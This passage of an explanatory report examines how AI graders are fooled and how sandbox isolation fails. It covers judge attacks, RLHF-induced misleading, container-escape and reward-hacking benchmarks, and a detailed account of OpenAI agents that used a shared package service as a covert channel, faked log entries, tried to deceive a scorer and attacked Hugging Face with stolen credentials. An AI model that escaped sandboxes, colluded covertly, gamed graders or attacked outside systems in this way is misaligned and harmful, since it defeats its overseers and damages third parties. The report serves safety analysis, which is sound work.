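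A grader has to read the output it is grading, but claims about the output's quality can often be removed first. The grader can judge a program without the covering note, or a mathematical answer without a sentence saying it has already been checked. An essay may have no such removable part, because the argument that might mislead the grader is also the work to be graded.

### Several judges, and judges trained on attacks

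A natural response to a trick that fools one judge is to use several different judges. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing the verdicts of a committee of models, because a filter that looks for commands will miss an attack that works through content. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that voting gives partial protection, but warns that an attacker can keep generating candidates until a judge wrongly accepts one.

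If three judges each accept 30% of bad candidates and their mistakes are independent, all three will accept the same bad candidate only 2.7% of the time. But in a pool of 100 bad candidates, the chance that at least one gets past all three is 94%. Real judges' mistakes are also not independent. Liu and colleagues' model fooled three judges from two developers with the same kind of trick, and many of the attack texts that Li and colleagues found using some judges also worked on others. Asking the same judge several times protects even less, and Zhao and colleagues found that majority voting did not reliably stop their empty replies.

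Developers can also train a judge to reject known attacks. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model-written solutions to their first sentences and labelled these fragments as wrong. Judges trained on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary examples accepted almost none of the ten empty replies. The smaller of these judges still agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers. But when Li and colleagues tested one such judge with their larger pool, at least one piece of text succeeded on between 2% and 10% of wrong answers.

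The variety of training examples can matter more than their number. When Li and colleagues trained Omni-Judge on examples drawn evenly from nine types of attack, the success rate of unfamiliar attacks fell from 30.4% to 10.0%. Examples drawn from the same pool without this balance left the rate at about 32%.

They also tested whether a judge trained this way would stay reliable while another model learned from its marks. With the original Qwen3-30B judge, training collapsed into false passes in 5 of 10 runs on one set of maths problems and 3 of 10 on another. No run collapsed with the trained judge. This is encouraging, but ten runs without a collapse rule out only collapse rates above about 26% at 95% confidence. These judges also had a correct answer to compare with, which a judge of essays or plans usually lacks.

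More capable judges aren't reliably safer. Gros and Gleave's attacks worked less often on GPT-5.4 than on its smaller version, but Zhao and colleagues found that larger judges were often more vulnerable to empty replies. In one model family that Wang, Chi and Jiang tested, resistance to arguments improved from the smallest size to the middle one and then levelled off.

### An analyst that adopted the agent's viewpoint

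Reading a long account from one side can also mislead a judge. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers studied about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from OpenAI agents that had used an unauthorised message board. More than half of the board's users, about 700 agents, later took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Most transcripts were too long to read, so the researchers had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. The researchers found that this model "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reviewing.

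In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's account didn't make clear that the agent's actions were malicious and deceptive. A second analyst who reviewed the case suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

METR gives no rate for this error. It saw no specific sign that the analyst was lying but couldn't rule it out. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were also based on GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR did not test whether a different model would have been more critical. Better instructions helped somewhat. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' mistakes, but the investigation had only six days on site.

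A judge that grades an agent by its transcript reads the agent's reasons for each step along with the record of what it did. Removing the reasoning would reduce its influence on the grade, but would also remove some of the best evidence of what the agent was trying to do.

### Training on human approval

People have the same basic problem as language-model judges, since they can only grade prose by letting it affect what they think. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave early experimental evidence that training can exploit this. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model to produce outputs that people would approve of. Developers usually automate the approval step by imitating people's judgments, because asking people about every output would cost too much.

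Wen and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they could write and run their own tests on the programs. They were paid more for correct judgments.

Training the model made the evaluators approve more of its outputs, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were correct barely more often. The evaluators also became worse at spotting mistakes. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after it in one setup. For wrong programs, the share they accepted rose by 18.3 points.

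The trained models had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers and to argue for them consistently. The models' programs were harder to read, contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, and passed the evaluators' simple tests. Wen and colleagues had trained the models with an automatic substitute for these evaluators' verdicts, but the tricks also worked on the evaluators. Similarly, Liu and colleagues' model fooled judges it had never trained against.

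The models were small and the time limits tight, so the effect may differ in size for current models or for experts with more time. Later work makes the general mechanism more plausible. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues formally that models will learn flattery when human feedback favours agreement over accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites data in which human raters tended to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs, and mentions that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

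### What the persuasion studies imply for graders

AI systems have since become better than skilled people at changing minds in written conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), compared them with professional canvassers, champion debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts had prepared and could win £1,000 bonuses. They were nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations.

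Covert persuasion has been much less effective in everyday use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot quietly argued against users' opinions on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point over eight weeks, whereas one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The gap was smaller on the study's three-question index, where the conversation was about ten times as effective.

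Neither persuasion study measured grading, and a change of opinion isn't necessarily a mistake, since people may have heard a good argument for the first time. Graders can also have advantages that voters and donors lack, such as a reference answer, a way to test claims and pay that depends on accuracy. Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators for accuracy, and those who judged programs could also run tests, yet training the model made them worse at recognising errors. That result is more relevant to graders than either persuasion study, even though it comes from older models.

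In the covert study, people with weak views changed them no more than people with strong views did. The study therefore doesn't support the idea that graders, who seldom have a settled opinion of an output before they read it, are easier to influence than voters.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage in these conversations came from quickly producing more information, and that coached experts could match an AI held to human speed and message length. This suggests having graders read one short submission without conversing with the candidate, which gives the candidate less room to use that advantage. But a length limit also shortens honest explanations, and some correct answers need long ones.

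Covert persuasion had only a small effect on the chatbot's users, but it could affect graders more. The users were mostly talking about other things, while a grader reads the candidate closely to judge it. Velez and colleagues also measured the average effect of one chatbot's messages, whereas selection keeps whichever candidate the grader rated highest.

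## How isolation holds as systems grow more capable

Most of the protections described so far assume that the system producing the candidates stays inside its sandbox. SplitBench, for example, relies on its containers being secure. Greater capability can undermine this assumption, because a system may get better at finding flaws in its isolation, become more inclined to use them, or learn to cooperate with other runs that are supposed to be separate from it. These changes don't always happen together, so a system that could easily break out might rarely try.

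### Finding a way out

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) measured how often models can break out of containers. It used 18 tasks, each with a known flaw planted in or around a container. Each container ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so an escaped model would still be confined. The model was told to escape but not which flaw to use, and it succeeded if it read a secret string stored outside the container.

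In the original tests, GPT-5 escaped in 50% of attempts and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18%. The paper gives both 49% and 56% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. None of these models solved any task in the two hardest categories. Claude Mythos Preview, announced by Anthropic in April 2026, succeeded at least once on every task. It failed 14 times, always after the sandbox had crashed, which means a success rate of 84% if it made the planned 90 attempts. Part of the increase comes from a larger token budget. The newer models could use 100 million tokens per attempt instead of 2.5 million, and success generally rose with the budget.

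Newer models aren't always better at escaping. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of attempts, about half as often as GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have made it a weaker agent. But GPT-5.2 also stopped before its budget ran out in 92% of its failures, so reluctance may explain part of the drop.

These rates are for models told to escape from unmonitored containers with known flaws. They don't measure the chance of escape from a well-maintained container, and the tests didn't cover flaws in virtual machines. However, the models also found four ways out that the researchers hadn't planned, and AI has found previously unknown flaws in other software, such as the kernels of proof checkers. Many of the original attempts cost only about a dollar each, so an attacker can afford to make many. Marchand and colleagues cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre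 that ordinary containers are generally too weak a boundary on their own and that a virtual machine should be the minimum.

A sandbox also has to be more secure as the tasks inside it get harder. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) argues that a security test needs an environment more secure than its target. If an agent on an ordinary Linux system has to find a subtle flaw in a carefully reviewed encryption library, breaking out of the sandbox and reading the answers may be easier.

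### The inclination to cheat

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks, such as tracing faults through logs, in an environment with realistic shortcuts, including reading files meant for the grader, altering the checks and inventing the results of a skipped step. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% to 13.9%.

Capability did not determine the exploit rate. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks without any exploits, while OpenAI's o3 completed 87.9% and used exploits in 11.8% of runs. Training seems to matter more. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same design and initial training, but DeepSeek then trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. R1-Zero's exploit rate was 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for V3. The two models' later training differed in several ways, so this comparison can't prove that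 reinforcement learning was the cause.

Thaman then restricted access to files, protected the grading process and checked each step more strictly. Across all models and tasks, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed. These measures mainly removed opportunities for exploits, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the models became more honest. When Thaman instead made the honest work harder and left the shortcuts in place, the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. Even the two Claude 4.5 models, which had used no exploits on the standard tasks, used them in 1–2% of runs.

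In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found a similar pattern in coding agents that could read and edit their tests. On 145 clearly stated problems, three popular agents wrote the expected answers into their code or edited the tests 0.7–2.1% of the time. On another nine problems, where the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions, the agents wrote in the expected answers 22–44% of the time. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but the difference is large.

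ImpossibleBench is the extreme case, because its contradictory tests leave no honest way to pass. It measures something different from Thaman's benchmark, where an honest solution is always available. A high cheating rate on ImpossibleBench doesn't show that a model would cheat on a task it could solve.

The table gives the lowest and highest rates from Thaman's benchmark and EvilGenie, which count different kinds of behaviour. The last row covers programs that solve some inputs properly and guess the rest. Gabor and colleagues consider this less clear-cut than the other forms of cheating.

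| Test | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward Hacking Benchmark, standard tasks | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5) | 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |
| Reward Hacking Benchmark, hard tasks | 1.2% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 22.3% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |
| EvilGenie, clear problems | 0.7% (Codex and Gemini CLI) | 2.1% (Claude Code) |
| EvilGenie, faulty problems | 22% (Gemini CLI) | 44% (Codex) |
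| EvilGenie, clear problems, partial solutions | 0% (Gemini CLI) | 20.7% (Claude Code) |

Claude Opus 4.5 completed the most tasks in Thaman's benchmark and was one of the two models that cheated least. Gabor and colleagues found that Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less as they became more capable, but AISI found no clear trend. More capable models therefore don't generally cheat more, at least on tests like these.

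How models rank on cheating also depends on the test. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs in AISI's cybersecurity tests, slightly less than the older GPT-5.4. But in METR's tests, Forkast reports, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated.

A falling cheating rate on a fixed benchmark can also be misleading. Gabor and colleagues warn that cheating may have moved to the harder tasks that people give to more capable models. Some models also try to work out what a test is measuring. According to Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol did this in one set of safety tests, though it guessed completely wrong in about 70% of the samples.

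The 0.8% cheating rate that remained after Thaman tightened the environment is still too high for a large search to rely on. If each run has an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, a pool of 100 runs has a 55% chance of containing at least one that cheats. How often those attempts succeed depends on the isolation and on the model's ability to get past it, so a more capable model can be more dangerous even if it tries to cheat less often.

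### When separate runs share what they learn

The pool-size formula assumes that runs are independent. Suppose 1,000 agents work separately, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a flaw in the grader. If they can't communicate, one agent finds it on average, and the other 999 produce candidates that don't exploit it. If they can communicate, there is a 63% chance that at least one agent finds the flaw, and then all 1,000 can use it. The average number of agents that know about the flaw rises from 1 to about 632, and removing every candidate that used it might leave none to select.

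Communication also helps agents study the grader. A run normally ends when the agent submits its work, so the agent never learns how the grader handled it. A group of agents can sacrifice one member's run so that the others learn how the grader handles a submission.

OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI says that some models learned during training to improvise other channels when they didn't have the tool, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rates of more serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing prohibited data, and of probing systems outside the agents' task rose sharply. METR notes that improvised message boards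 have also appeared in incidents with other companies' agents.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Its test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must use a given vulnerability in a program to capture a flag, a secret string that shows the attack worked. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Tens of thousands of agents ran in separate sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could all reach one permitted service, which supplied software packages.

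Many of the tasks were impossible. There were 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Agents with large budgets could spend days looking for another way to pass. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The trouble had started two months earlier, in May, when an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note in the package service asking for it. Other agents found the note and added their own. By late May, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, and a team at OpenAI had noticed some of this activity. In late June, agents gained administrator control of the service. A security alert on June 27 led staff to the agents' message board, but those on call advised that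 the test didn't have to stop.

A week later, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and stopped giving new runs the login that agents had shared. Tests resumed on July 7. By the end of the next day, agents had reached the internet again and started new message boards. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the package service as a covert channel to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

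Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task from published information about the benchmark. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) cites OpenAI's statement that most agents had already obtained the correct flag this way. They could have submitted it, but after reading the benchmark's paper, they expected a second grader to read their transcripts and reject any flag captured without exploiting the intended vulnerability, a check OpenAI had not included.

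The agents spent days trying to deceive a grader that didn't exist. They tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack, alter the records of their own actions and learn how the scorer worked. Before submitting, some agents left behind small programs to report what happened next. One of these reports revealed part of the command that ran the scorer, which the agent could not have learned on its own. METR sampled 30 agents and found that 9 had received assignments that came originally from a single coordinating agent.

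The group also wasted a lot of effort. Agents overrode one another's work, confidently predicted system resets that never came and sometimes destroyed their own runs in failed experiments. They hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer by the end of the period METR studied.

On July 10, an agent found working logins for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, exposed on the public internet and shared them on the message board. The agents were looking for earlier ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face. The next day they exploited flaws in the company's systems and ran their own commands on its servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers, and they copied private code and data. Many agents stopped suddenly on July 12, for reasons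 METR couldn't determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Among 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and it was the main motive for about 60. About 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' runs. AI analysts classified these motives, and METR had little time to check the results. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them.

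The attack could not help the agents pass the check, because there was no check. It is less certain that they gained no score, because METR didn't examine their final submissions. An agent that gave up on deception and submitted its calculated flag would have received full marks. *Benchmark Contamination* leaves open whether the episode affected any reported score.

The records are also somewhat uncertain. METR found small faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if the graders and monitors use a different record from the one METR received. *Singularity-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, addresses this problem with an external log that the agent cannot read or write.

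### The assumptions that failed

The table shows what OpenAI was relying on at each stage and what happened instead.

| Date | Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in separate sandboxes can't communicate | They left notes in the package service they all used |
| Late June | Agents can't take over the package service | They gained administrator control |
| June 27 | A serious alert will stop the test | Staff investigated but let it continue |
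| July 7–8 | A rebuilt service is safe to use | Agents found new flaws and a new way to leave messages |
| July 8 | Agents can't find out the flags | They calculated the flags from published information |
| July 8–9 | Blocking direct internet access keeps agents offline | They sent requests through the package service |
| July 10–13 | Monitoring will catch an attack in progress | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack only on July 20 |

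Agents could calculate the benchmark's hidden flags without breaking out of their sandboxes, so better sandboxes wouldn't have fixed the problem. OpenAI would have had to generate the flags from a secret that wasn't in the published code.

The other failures built on one another. Once agents could leave notes, all of them could use what one agent discovered. When OpenAI rebuilt the service without recognising the importance of the message board, it removed the messages but left agents a place to write new ones. The research model had also been in training while agents were using the earlier message board, so it may already have learned to look for such channels.

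### What OpenAI changed

After tracing the attack to its own agents in July, OpenAI blocked the sandboxes' access to the package service and later removed the service from that research environment. It also required every run there to use a small virtual machine. By August, it was restricting outbound connections to an approved list. It controlled the sandbox and the surrounding network separately so that one failure would not open both.

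OpenAI also expanded the automatic monitoring of its models' written reasoning and actions. The most serious alerts now reach staff at any hour, who should pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. According to OpenAI, this system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Earlier alerts had reached staff too, so the rule about pausing may matter as much as the monitoring.

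Before the incident, this monitoring had focused on models that OpenAI's staff used for coding, not on research runs like these. OpenAI has since extended it to reinforcement learning and to evaluations of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every run in which a model is connected to tools.

When OpenAI published its report, it was still developing other parts of the plan: tools that use its own models to test the security of its research systems, a way for staff to halt evaluations across the company, and a system to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

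### Did isolation fail, or only this isolation?

Some observers think the incident shows that isolation can't hold capable systems. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* lists "Containers don't contain" among its lessons and blames flaws in the operating system's kernel. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) concludes from recent incidents that determined agents can also escape from virtual machines. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus expects more such incidents and sees no guarantee against them.

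Not For Private Gain's *sept 2026 update* (2026) puts more weight on OpenAI's choices. It emphasises that a team at OpenAI saw agents communicating as early as May but didn't understand what this meant. OpenAI had also connected all the sandboxes to one service, switched off safeguards and let the test continue after the June alert. The company accepts that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

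AISI had a similar case with a better outcome. It accidentally gave a model an impossible cybersecurity task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off an alert, caused no damage and leaked nothing. AISI believes the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. But this was one test of one model, which didn't have hundreds of others to help it.

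The events of July 9 partly support both views. Two agents gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes, so that layer failed. When the second agent tried to reach the internet directly, OpenAI's network controls stopped it, and it got out through the package service instead. Ten days later, agents broke out of a container on OpenAI's own systems using a kernel flaw that was already public, which a timely update might have prevented. But agents also found several previously unknown flaws in the package service, which no update could have fixed in time. The evidence against ordinary containers is therefore strong, but the incident provides much less evidence about a well-maintained virtual machine with no shared services.

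The missing safeguards probably affected how inclined the agents were to attack more than they affected how strong the sandbox was. OpenAI later found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym when given the instructions and software setup of its public products. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, and one working discovery could still have spread to the others.

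To separate the two explanations, researchers could give the same models the same impossible tasks and large budgets, but with fully updated software, a virtual machine for each agent, no shared service and staff who act on alerts. They could then restore the weaknesses one at a time. If agents escaped only when the shared service returned, the main cause would be OpenAI's design. If they still escaped from the strongest setup, and newer models did so more often than older ones, the problem would lie with isolation itself.

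The experiment would have to be large, because OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents. Ruling out escape rates above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 runs without an escape. The experiment should also let the attacking agents keep notes from earlier runs, since agents in the real incident learned from one another.

Abdollahi and colleagues propose a stronger design that researchers could test in this way. It pairs each agent's virtual machine with a second one that controls all the agent's network and storage traffic, and the hardware keeps the two apart. File access and the delay on small messages get less than 15% worse. Network capacity falls by half or more, though the team says this has little effect on typical agent tasks. These figures don't measure how often a capable agent would get through the protection.

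If a model later broke through the virtual machines or network controls that OpenAI added to strengthen its isolation, that would be much stronger evidence that isolation is failing against capable systems than if it reached the internet through another permitted service. The second kind of breach would mean OpenAI had repeated a known mistake.
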